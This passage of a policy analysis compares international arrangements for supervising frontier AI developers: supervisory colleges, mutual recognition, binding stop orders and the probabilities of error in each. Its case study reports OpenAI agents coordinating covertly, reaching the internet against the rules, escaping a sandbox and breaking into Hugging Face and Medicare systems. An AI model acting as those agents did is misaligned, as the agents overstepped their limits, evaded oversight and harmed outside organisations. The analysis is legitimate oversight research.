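He acknowledges that foreign developers would have to obey the rules without voting on them, and that their staff could not get the security clearances some tests require. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign model to American customers until the body had certified it. He defends this as normal, since foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges also follow rules they did not write.

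That comparison works for sales in the United States, but less well for a South African company that uses an American model, because a decision in Washington could determine whether and when the model reached South Africa. TechCentral makes this criticism and adds that the plan would leave the US government's export-control powers untouched. In the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Vinh Nguyen and his colleagues expect allies to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Thomas mentions a longer-term Google proposal for mutual recognition, under which each country would test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals. American testers would still make most decisions about frontier models under that arrangement.

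Hassabis wanted the body to be operating by the end of 2026. As of early December, no such body appears to exist, and the administration has not announced a decision on the Bessent plan.

### A statutory agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed in June that the government should test models before release, but wanted a federal agency like the FAA with legal power to block unsafe ones. A developer could not withdraw from the agency's oversight, as it can from other arrangements in this field. The agency could also sign agreements with foreign authorities as an equal, which a private body would find harder. But passing a statute and hiring staff would take time, and the president could still influence the agency through appointments.

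Nothing like Amodei's agency exists either. The most developed bill appears to be the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one congressman wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee consider the bill in September. Congress was still considering the bill in late October. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a separate Senate bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

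The November elections may have improved the prospects for such bills. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. But a bill would still need either President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's new "Super Intelligence Force", has said existing laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. His group is due to report around the start of February 2027.

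### The White House Accord

The measures the administration has actually adopted are much lighter. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

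The Accord now has some target dates. After officials met with the companies on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they will also aim to have the board committees meet and minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

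Auditors could produce evidence useful to regulators elsewhere, particularly on whether a company can detect an agent that leaves its test environment. But their reports will go to the company's board committee, and the published terms give no official, American or foreign, a right to read them.

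## How would a supervisory college for a frontier AI developer work?

A supervisory college would give officials abroad a regular way to question a developer, something the White House Accord does not provide. No frontier AI developer appears to have a college yet, and the closest proposals each include only some of a college's features.

*From principles to practice* (Borgogno and Perrazzelli, 2025) proposes a "shared monitoring scheme" for large language models. Regulators of finance, data protection, competition, intellectual property and telecommunications would first form a forum in each country, and the national forums would then share expertise across borders. Borgogno and Perrazzelli, who work at the Bank of Italy but write in a personal capacity, prefer this bottom-up approach because they think a comprehensive international agreement is unlikely soon. An international network of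 such forums has existed since June 2023. But the scheme covers a technology across many industries, and no group within it would be responsible for a single developer such as OpenAI or know its systems in detail.

Under the proposal for dedicated, continuous supervision, which builds on Wills's work, each developer would have a permanent team of officials with wide access, but the team would belong to one country. Other countries would have little part in supervision, except perhaps through an international body that checked national supervisors against common standards.

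*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a form of supervision that would start without governments. Each laboratory would agree by contract to host an independent team with the same access as an employee, paid from a pooled fund and able to halt a short list of actions. The paper cites as a precedent the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks by agreement before the United States had a central bank. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends.

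None of these is a college, because none brings together authorities from several countries to supervise one company. That part has to come from banking, and applying it to AI is an inference not found in any of these sources. The table shows the basis for each part of a possible design.

| Design choice | Possible arrangement | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership | The home safety body chairs, with a host that has legal powers as deputy | Inference from banking |
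| Countries | A small core and a wider group | Inference from banking |
| Other regulators | A national forum behind each seat | Adapted from Borgogno and Perrazzelli |
| Legal basis | A contract with the developer | Adapted from Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| Developer's file | Models, tests, incidents, near misses and dependence | Mostly inference from banking |
| Meetings | Specialists monthly, heads every four months | Borrowed from a French domestic network |
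| Emergencies | One official can order a short pause, and the group considers an extension | Adapted from Rosenbacke and colleagues |

### Who would lead it?

If the home authority chaired each college, as in banking, CAISI would lead the colleges for OpenAI and Anthropic, although it cannot order either company to do anything. The EU AI Office can give them orders, at least about models on the European market, but an American developer might share less with it than with CAISI.

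A reasonable compromise would be for CAISI to chair the college and the AI Office to be deputy. CAISI would organise the testing, and the AI Office could send a formal demand if the developer stopped answering questions about a model on the European market. The BCCI college suffered from a lead authority that didn't want the job, so the members should be able to meet without CAISI if it fails to call a meeting. If Congress created an agency with its own powers, that agency should take over as chair.

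A contract with the developer would partly make up for CAISI's lack of powers. In it, the developer could promise the college access to staff, records and internal models, and consent to members sharing its trade secrets with each other. That consent would remove one of the main legal obstacles to sharing information, though it would not let members share classified test results. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that contracts are weak. A laboratory facing a costly halt to its work could withdraw or move the work somewhere the contract does not reach. The college could require six months' notice and a public explanation, which would make withdrawal more embarrassing but would not prevent it.

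### Which countries and regulators would join?

Bank colleges choose members partly by how important the bank is to the host country. An AI college could offer a core seat to a country whose critical services depend heavily on the developer, or whose safety body can test frontier models. Britain and the EU would probably qualify on both grounds. The EU would need only one seat, since the Commission supervises general-purpose models for all 27 member states.

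A core of five or six members could see the sensitive material, while a wider group would receive summaries and question the developer's managers twice a year. Any country whose computers the developer's agents had entered should join the core for that incident. Under this rule, Australia would have joined the core for the inquiry into the Medicare breach, even if it were not a regular member.

If each of six members sent all five types of regulator that Borgogno and Perrazzelli discuss, the college would have 30 delegations, not counting cyber security agencies. It would be simpler for each member to send one delegation and have its national forum prepare the questions. Some forums would first need to add agencies. Britain's includes the regulators of privacy, competition, communications and financial conduct, but not the AI Security Institute or the National Cyber Security Centre. The French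 network does include the national cyber security agency.

Cyber agencies should also have a direct line to the developer, because intrusions need a response before a forum can meet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes July's events both to weaknesses in shared infrastructure and to models acting against the goals of their tasks. Cyber agencies could not handle both problems alone, because the second needs people who study how models behave. Financial supervisors would mainly attend sessions on outages and dependence, unless they had designated the developer as a critical third party and needed to coordinate their own oversight.

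### What would the developer have to supply?

The college would need a file that the developer kept up to date:

- every model in use, including those the company runs only internally, with its version, safeguards and tools
- the results of capability and safeguard tests
- incidents and near misses
- the critical services in each member country that use its models, including through distributors
- its plans for a long outage or the withdrawal of a model
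- the names of the people who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent

The last item comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who also want each laboratory to publish how long it took to build a new generation of models and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A college could compare the two times to ask whether the laboratory had started on the next model before resolving problems in the last one, though the comparison cannot show that a model is safe.

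Near misses are probably the most valuable part of the file, because the law mostly doesn't cover them. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no reporting deadline clearly applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no concrete harm. The contract could fill this gap by requiring a report within three days whenever an agent reaches the internet or gains administrator access without permission, even if it does no damage.

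A developer may fear that such reports will end up in court. Hugging Face, for example, told law enforcement about the July attack before anyone knew who was responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* could not say whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, the law is less clear about who is accountable for an agent's acts than about what the victim must report. The Commission has said that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The college could promise not to volunteer its files to prosecutors, who would have to obtain them through the courts. This would encourage candour but make some wrongdoing harder to punish.

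### How often would it meet, and what would it do in an emergency?

Borgogno and Perrazzelli describe two domestic groups that could serve as models. In France, the heads of the authorities meet every four months and their specialists meet monthly. In the Netherlands, a group of eight authorities meets in person twice a year for two or three hours, with shorter online meetings in between. The Dutch group met ten times in roughly its first sixteen months.

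The July breach suggests that the specialists should meet at least monthly. OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs about 46 days before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Monthly meetings would have given the specialists at least one opportunity to discuss the signs before the breach. If they had met every four months, the chance of a meeting in that period would have been 38%.

Even monthly meetings would be too slow in a crisis. Borgogno and Perrazzelli want coordination schemes that authorities can trigger "instantly", and suggest simulating crises in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. In a college, an official from the home authority who worked inside the company could order a pause of, say, 72 hours, and the core members would then decide whether to seek a longer one.

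The actions that can trigger a stop would need to be chosen carefully. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest very large training runs, the release of very capable models, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). In July, however, OpenAI restarted its tests inside a sandbox that it believed it had repaired. A college should therefore also be able to stop a developer from restarting tests after containment fails.

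### The Hugging Face breach, date by date

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, according to OpenAI (2026). Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The last two columns assume that the kind of college described above already existed.

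| Date | What people knew | What a college could have done | What it could not have done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Asked OpenAI to search its other runs for similar behaviour | Acted if the team's observation went no further |
| 27 June | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop | Questioned the advice and ordered a short pause | Ordered a pause without a contract |
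| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system, and switched it off | Held an emergency call and sent in outside experts | Known that Hugging Face would be the target |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests | Delayed the restart until outsiders had checked the repairs | Guaranteed that they would find every weakness |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise | Very little | Warned of an attack that OpenAI had not noticed |
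| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unidentified AI agent | Asked OpenAI to check its own records for a match | Prevented the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its agents | Warned other governments that day | Given them a complete list of affected systems |

The best opportunity for a pause was the restart on 7 July, two days after OpenAI discovered a serious compromise and four days before the break-in began. A pause would have postponed the danger, but would have removed it only if the reviewers had found what OpenAI's own engineers had missed. The agents later got out through a weakness that was unknown at the time.

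A college might not have known enough to order that pause. OpenAI's report says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other, although another team had seen signs of it in May. A college briefed by those leaders would have been just as badly informed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that people inside the laboratory, with full access, took about two months to recognise what the first signs meant. This evidence favours placing an official in the company who can read logs and talk to engineers over holding meetings with its managers.

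Questions in late May could also have helped beyond Hugging Face. The first signs came 23 days before an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal. If a wider search had led OpenAI to tighten controls on all its agents, it might have prevented the Medicare intrusion too, though the two incidents may not have had the same cause. The search might also have uncovered earlier activity on Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that agents had hijacked user accounts there and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI's report describes agents using other people's Hugging Face credentials that month, but says no evidence connects its most extensive example to the July attack.

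OpenAI discovered its role partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that three days later OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials OpenAI's agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. On 16 July, a college could have asked for a comparison of records. Since nobody yet knew whose model was involved, CAISI would have had to make the same request to every developer. This could have saved up to four days. It would still have been too late for Hugging Face, but perhaps soon enough to stop agents that were still gaining new access inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

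In its account of its response, OpenAI mentions security advisers, independent researchers and affected companies, but does not say that it told any public authority. It reportedly did tell the European Commission before the news became public, but it made the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so the Commission can't have had much more than a day's notice. The AI Office had no enforcement powers then, so it could only have asked for cooperation. Even after the technical report came out, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed, which a college could have pursued in private.

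### Capture, leaks and delay

Officials in a college are less likely to come to share the company's interests, because the developer would have to win over several authorities instead of one. But as long as access is voluntary, the developer can be less helpful to members who ask awkward questions. Wills suggests moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, making them wait before they can work for a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. The last of these would suit AI colleges particularly well. If the colleges for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all asked in the same month how staff report an escaped agent, they might also find a weakness common to the whole industry, a kind of weakness that separate bank colleges tend to miss.

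Money is another source of influence. The rules that Rosenbacke and colleagues draft for their independent body would limit each contributor to 20% of its funding. That requires at least five contributors, and because there are few frontier developers, the researchers would also have the body collect from large investors. Governments could avoid the problem by funding a college from taxes, but a hostile government could then cut its share.

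The risk of leaks rises with each person who reads the file. Suppose each official has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others. With ten readers, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 60 readers, ten from each of six members, it is about 45%. A college should therefore keep the number of readers low, and nobody in it needs a copy of the model.

Whether a college would be too slow depends on what it has to decide. EU bank colleges can take four months to agree on a capital requirement, and six governments would have been unlikely to agree on anything between 5 and 7 July. That is a good reason to let one official order the first pause. Any member could warn the others immediately, without waiting for agreement.

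### The United States, China and smaller countries

The most serious objection is that the United States would be unwilling to take part. Borgogno and Perrazzelli describe a United States that puts rapid development and national security first, while China emphasises social control and the EU emphasises rights and safety. The current administration prefers voluntary commitments, and it could use another order like the one in June to deny a college's foreign members access to a model.

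Washington might still accept a modest version. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* says the company already works with both CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, so a college could begin with regular joint meetings between those two bodies and the developer. CAISI would chair the meetings and control what classified material left the country. In return, it would hear early about harm abroad that American officials might otherwise miss. If Washington refused, Britain and the EU could meet without it. Borgogno and Perrazzelli consider them natural partners because their standards on finance and data protection are similar. But Britain and the EU would depend heavily on what the company volunteered, except where the AI Office could compel an answer.

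Chinese developers would remain outside an American developer's college, and American companies could complain that their rivals faced less scrutiny. A college would mainly take up a developer's staff time. A pause would be a greater burden, but one of 72 hours is unlikely to decide a race between countries. Host countries could form a college for a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek without Beijing's participation. This might at least coordinate the dozen separate European investigations into DeepSeek. The host countries would learn less about the developer's internal work, however, and Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that once anyone can download a model, there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside.

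Smaller countries may find even membership too expensive. The Dutch department that coordinates oversight of algorithms received €1 million from 2023, with a planned increase to €3.6 million by 2026, and it deals only with Dutch regulators. Few small states could spend that much and also send experts to a separate college for each developer. The bottom-up approach could widen the gap in regulatory capacity between countries, because it starts with those that already have capable regulators.

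Small countries could share a seat, as most members of the International Monetary Fund do on its executive board. One of them could send an expert to the core meetings and report back to the others. Emergency warnings should go to every affected country, whether or not it has a seat. To act on a warning, a country needs little more than a contact point monitored day and night, unlike the Australian inbox that received OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach.

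## Should one country's finding about a frontier developer bind the others?

A country that receives an emergency warning about a model still has to decide how to respond. If the first authority's finding were binding, the country would have to follow it. This would save time if the authority was right, but would spread its mistake if it was wrong. The balance between these effects depends on whether the finding concerns systemic significance, safety, an incident or a breach. For safety findings, it also depends heavily on whether the authority cleared the model or stopped it.

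### Significance

The best argument for making one country's finding binding on others is that much of the evidence is the same everywhere, including the developer's debts and the abilities of its unreleased models. Few countries could assess either alone. If each had to make its own finding, a developer could contest the same facts in dozens of places, and the smallest authorities would probably give up.

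Countries differ in how much they depend on a developer, as they do with New Zealand's banks, so one country's finding that a developer is unimportant should never bind another. Adopting a foreign finding that a developer is important does less damage, although it could impose heavy duties on a developer with hardly any local users. Countries could accept a foreign finding on capability or finances unless the developer disproves it, and still measure their own dependence.

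### Clearing a model

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes the commercial case for accepting foreign approvals. Certified companies would reach foreign markets more easily and wouldn't have to prove the same thing in every country. International accreditation networks already support mutual recognition in other industries, and the paper proposes extending them to AI.

There is also a practical reason to recognise another country's findings. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for treaties and other agreements, points out that safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, because these tests require deep access and security clearance. Other institutes would then probably have to recognise the results.

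However, the same review cites the UK AI Security Institute's statement that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function". Small changes to a test's wording can alter the result considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. If one country's clearance bound the others, an authority that found a danger would still have to leave the model on sale. European regulators would have been in this position with the 737 MAX if they had been unable to ground it.

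Countries could recognise narrower certificates instead. An auditor can use a written standard to check a developer's emergency procedures or its protection against theft, and inspectors already do similar work at nuclear plants. Authorities could also accept each other's test results as evidence without accepting each other's findings.

### Stopping a model

The case for binding other countries is stronger when one country orders a developer to stop selling a model. If the order is mistaken, the developer can put the model back on sale, but nobody can undo an attack on a power grid carried out with the model's help. An order that applies in only one country also gives little protection if attackers can rent the same model from a company in a neighboring country.

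However, Scholefield and her co-authors discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's view that if a model doesn't show a dangerous ability in testing, it is probably safe in that respect, but a model that does show the ability may still be harmless. For example, a model that answers biology questions well can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. On this view, a regulator's decision to clear a model is more reliable than a decision to stop it.

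Righetti is right that a high score on an easy test proves little. But a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to get a high one. A reasonable compromise is for one country's stop order to bind the others only if it is based on something another team can repeat, such as a working attack on real software, and not just on a high score on a written test.

Some proposals in the review would put the burden of proof on developers, requiring them to show that their models are safe before continuing. Supporters of these proposals admit that developers can't yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. If every country had to stop developers that lacked this proof, a strict standard could keep almost every frontier model off the market.

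### Incidents and breaches

After an incident, it would be safer to make the home authority's warning binding, so that every recipient has to check its systems, but leave its account of the cause open to dispute. The best argument for making the account binding too is that the home authority may be the only one that has seen the developer's logs, and two conflicting official accounts could delay repairs. But the home authority may rely too heavily on the developer's version of events, and the country whose computers an agent entered has logs of its own.

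Authorities would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for systems to report and classify incidents quickly and accurately.

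A finding of breach is the hardest kind for other countries to adopt because it depends on a particular law. Making it binding would prevent contradictory rulings on the same conduct, but both rulings may be correct where the laws differ. If every country accepted the finding and then imposed its own fine, the developer would pay several times for one act. Sharing the established facts instead would let each country apply its own law, and an agreement to take earlier fines into account would reduce the repeated penalties.

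National security is another obstacle. Schwab and colleagues left national security out of their survey because AI laws in the twenty jurisdictions frequently exempt it and governments often regulate it through unpublished rules. A foreign authority can't sensibly apply a finding without access to the rule behind it.

### Five authorities, one model

To compare the drawbacks of each rule, suppose five authorities test the same model. Each misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. These rates are invented, since nobody has published real ones.

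| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The home authority's decision binds all | 20% | 5% |
| Any single stop binds all | 0.03% | 23% |
| Three of the five decide for all | 5.8% | 0.1% |

If any single stop binds everyone, a dangerous model gets through only when all five authorities miss it:

0.2^5 = 0.03%

A safe model stays on sale only if none of the five flags it, so the chance of a wrongful stop is:

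1 − 0.95^5 = 23%

Under majority rule, a dangerous model gets through if three, four or five authorities miss it:

(10 × 0.2^3 × 0.8^2) + (5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8) + 0.2^5 = 5.8%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three authorities make the mistake, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four do. Replacing 20% with 5% in the same calculation gives the 0.1% for safe models.

If no country's finding binds the others, each country misses 20% of dangerous models, the same as under the home rule. But the chance that at least one of the five leaves a given dangerous model on sale is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. One country's miss matters little to the others if the danger is bad medical advice to local patients, but it could expose all five if the model helps people break into foreign networks.

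The choice between the second and third rules depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to stop a safe one. If ten of 100 models were dangerous, letting any single authority stop a model for everyone would catch about 0.6 more dangerous models than majority rule and wrongly stop about 20 more safe ones. The single-authority rule is therefore worth using only if missing a dangerous model does more than about 35 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. That condition seems easily met for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but not for one that writes convincing spam.

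The calculation also assumes that mistakes are honest, but a home authority may be lenient with a company that employs thousands of the country's citizens. If it missed 40% of dangerous models instead of 20%, the overall miss rate would be 40% under the first rule but only 8.9% under majority rule.

### When authorities make the same mistake

The gains from combining five authorities depend on their making different mistakes, but they may make the same ones if they all run the same tests or read the same file from the developer. Scholefield and her colleagues note that developers may have a conflict of interest when they design tests that could reveal dangers in their own products. All five authorities could miss a danger that the developer left out of the file, much as European experts missed the 737 MAX software that nobody had pointed out to them.

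Suppose half of each authority's mistakes have a shared cause of this kind. Each authority still misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones, but all five now miss the same 10% of dangerous models and flag the same 2.5% of safe ones.

| Rule | Half of mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The home authority's decision binds all | 20% missed, 5% wrongly stopped | 20% missed, 5% wrongly stopped |
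| Any single stop binds all | 10% missed, 14% wrongly stopped | 20% missed, 5% wrongly stopped |
| Three of the five decide for all | 11% missed, 2.5% wrongly stopped | 20% missed, 5% wrongly stopped |

The rule that one authority's stop binds all the others now misses about 300 times as many dangerous models as it did when the authorities' mistakes were independent. If the authorities share every mistake, five verdicts provide no more information than one.

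Sharing evidence can make a group of authorities less accurate even if each member becomes more accurate. Suppose it cuts the five authorities' individual miss rate from 20% to 12%, but leaves them all missing the same dangerous models. The group would then miss 12% of dangerous models under every rule, while a majority vote of independent authorities that each miss 20% would miss about 6%. It is unclear how much real safety bodies' mistakes overlap. The British and American institutes got different results for OpenAI's o1, which suggests some independence, but both had the developer's help. At least one authority in any group should therefore design its own tests and question engineers directly.

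### Certifying countries instead of companies

Countries could also judge each other's oversight in advance, so they wouldn't need to argue about every model. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country's AI regulation met agreed minimum standards, much as ICAO audits aviation oversight. National regulators would still deal with the developers, which should reassure governments that worry about foreign inspectors learning trade secrets.

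Countries would have an incentive to get certified because participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Participants could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to write these bans into its own law before it could be certified. Enforcement would then depend less on governments acting together, which they usually struggle to do, and they would have to coordinate if they wanted to avoid enforcing the bans.

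To protect weaker countries, the proposal would let the organisation monitor companies for governments that lack the staff, and would give countries without frontier developers seats on its board. Three of the researchers, Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the scheme and let others join later.

Certifying a country is easier than certifying every new version of a model, but it provides less information about any particular model. The FAA would surely have passed an inspection in 2017, the year it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. If the minimum standards required legal powers, the United States, home to most frontier developers, would currently fail, because CAISI can't compel a developer to do anything. Other members would then have to ban goods made with American AI, which could include a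 German car whose engineers used Claude to write its software. Few governments would carry out that threat, and American officials would know it.

### An international agency with inspectors

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would set common safeguards above the national systems, check compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. Unlike Trager's organisation, which would mainly examine governments, it could examine companies and data centres directly, though Belfield considers this a difference of degree. Only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips.

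Belfield answers three common criticisms of the nuclear comparison:

- Critics say that governments don't agree on the danger, as they did about nuclear weapons in 1957. He replies that the leading governments already see a possible threat to national security, and that test results will supply the missing evidence.
- They say that software is harder to inspect than uranium. He replies that training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, and that only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making the chips.
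- They say that the IAEA has failed. He points out that 178 of the UN's 193 member states belong to it, and that most assessments are favourable.

The second reply is the most convincing, but it depends on his assumption that progress will keep requiring more computing power. He concedes that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case. One of his starting points, the American order on reporting large training runs, is already gone because President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

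An agency's inspectors could give host countries evidence that doesn't come from the home authority. But if governments closed their own testing teams and relied on the agency, they would all be exposed to its mistakes. Its findings also wouldn't necessarily bind anyone to act. As Trager and his co-authors note, the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, which may or may not respond.

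Scholefield and her colleagues go further and propose a treaty that would let a network of national safety institutes pause the development of a model above a set amount of training compute if its risks were unacceptable. They also report that other researchers doubt such a treaty is possible soon, because the United States and China are rivals and ratification is slow.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

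On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched a joint statement with 20 other leaders (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model's capabilities cross an agreed threshold.

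Calling a meeting doesn't bind the participants. The statement doesn't create an agency, define the thresholds or require any tests (Hindustan Times, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it when it launched.

Almost all the signatories would be host authorities for the leading models. They include Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the president of the European Commission. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explains in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that his country signed because the risks cross borders. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement and had warned the week before against "a race to the bottom on AI safety". His warning is a good argument for binding minimum standards,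 but the countries best placed to start such a race did not sign.

The Russian news article *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) reports that in October, 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international oversight body. They also wanted developers to disconnect models from outside networks during testing, and they asked for a register of serious security incidents that would eventually become public. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission responded that the EU AI Act already provides enough protection, though this is true at most for countries that can use the Act.

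The Paris Call of 9 November has stronger support from industry. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut models down, but the text sets no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) describes a planned public directory of non-sensitive test results. The directory would help smaller authorities, but it could also encourage them all to rely on the same evidence.

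### Defenders of national discretion

The most direct opposition comes from the US government. At the UN in September, President Trump ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme" to govern AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He wanted to encourage the technology and keep the American lead. An international body could slow American companies and help their competitors, but his objection would not stop other countries from making binding agreements among themselves.

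At the same meeting, French President Emmanuel Macron made a different argument for discretion. He wanted every region to be able to examine the models it uses, so that it wouldn't depend on a few private companies. Separate examinations would also help because teams with their own methods are less likely to miss the same problem. But few countries can afford a team that could examine a frontier model, and a country without one would be guessing when it decided whether to accept another country's finding.

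Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favours closer technical exchanges but thinks countries may monitor models in different ways. Governments can reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept even when they agree on the facts. For example, a country with few doctors might accept a medical model that makes occasional errors, while one with plenty of doctors might refuse it.

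### A duty to respond or explain

Countries could agree on a middle option between full discretion and a binding finding, in which none of them may simply ignore a foreign warning. Similarly, the European Systemic Risk Board can't order EU governments or regulators to follow its recommendations, but those that don't must explain why.

If British testers found a reliable way around an American model's safeguards, they would send the finding to the other members. Each member would then have ten working days to restrict the model, show that its local version is unaffected, or publish its reasons for accepting the risk, though it could give classified reasons in private. CAISI would have to reply too, although it couldn't order the developer to fix the problem.

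A rule that members must answer each other's findings requires few resources and leaves every country free to disagree. Its main weakness is that a government can comply with an empty reply. It could also overwhelm small authorities. If each of 20 members issued five findings a year, every member would have 95 to answer. Small countries could adopt another member's reply, but they would repeat any mistakes in it, so the duty should cover only findings about serious dangers.

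### A stop that expires

A short stop does much less harm than a permanent one, which changes the earlier comparison. Under one possible rule, any of the five authorities could stop a model for 14 days, but the stop would end unless at least three of them confirmed it. If the authorities made mistakes independently, 23% of safe models would be paused, but only about 0.1% would stay off the market after the 14 days. The initial pause would average about three days across all safe models. Almost every dangerous model would be stopped at first, but about 6% would return to the market or never leave it because too few authorities recognised the danger.

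The two weeks help only if the other authorities use them to investigate. If they rerun the first authority's test, they may reproduce a false alarm. The first authority should share its method, and at least one other authority should try a different method. An authority should also need new evidence to stop the same model again. Otherwise, it could ban the model permanently by renewing the order every 14 days.

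Such a pause is easiest to justify before a model is released. Once hospitals use the model, switching it off may cause more harm than leaving it on. The authority could instead block new customers or disable the risky function, such as unsupervised access to other computers.

The United States is very unlikely to let Kenya switch off an American model in America, even for a day. A realistic agreement might make orders to stop a model binding only between host countries and require the home country's authority to respond to them. Attackers could still use the model from the United States, so the agreement would protect users in host countries much better than it would protect networks from foreign hackers.

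### Accepting significance without the remedy

Countries could also agree on the facts but choose their own response, as the United States does when it accepts JPMorgan's place on the global bank list but sets its own capital surcharge. If American officials found that a developer's failure could spread losses through the cloud industry, Brazil could accept that finding without repeating the research. It could then require a plan for moving local customers to another supplier, or decide it needed no extra rules.

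Sharing a finding but letting each country choose its own remedy works well for dependence and financial exposure, where local duties mostly protect local users. It works less well for dangerous capabilities. If nine countries require strict safeguards on a hacking tool and a tenth requires none, attackers will go to the tenth. For these dangers, countries would need a common minimum remedy as well as a common finding, though each could be stricter.

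### Sovereignty and the right to leave

A government that accepts a binding rule by treaty gives up some control, but it can limit how much by insisting on a narrow scope, an expiry date and a right to leave. Bank regulators similarly limit their commitment by accepting each other's countercyclical buffers only up to a ceiling. Parliaments may also have to change national law, since an authority usually can't punish a company merely because a foreign authority asks it to.

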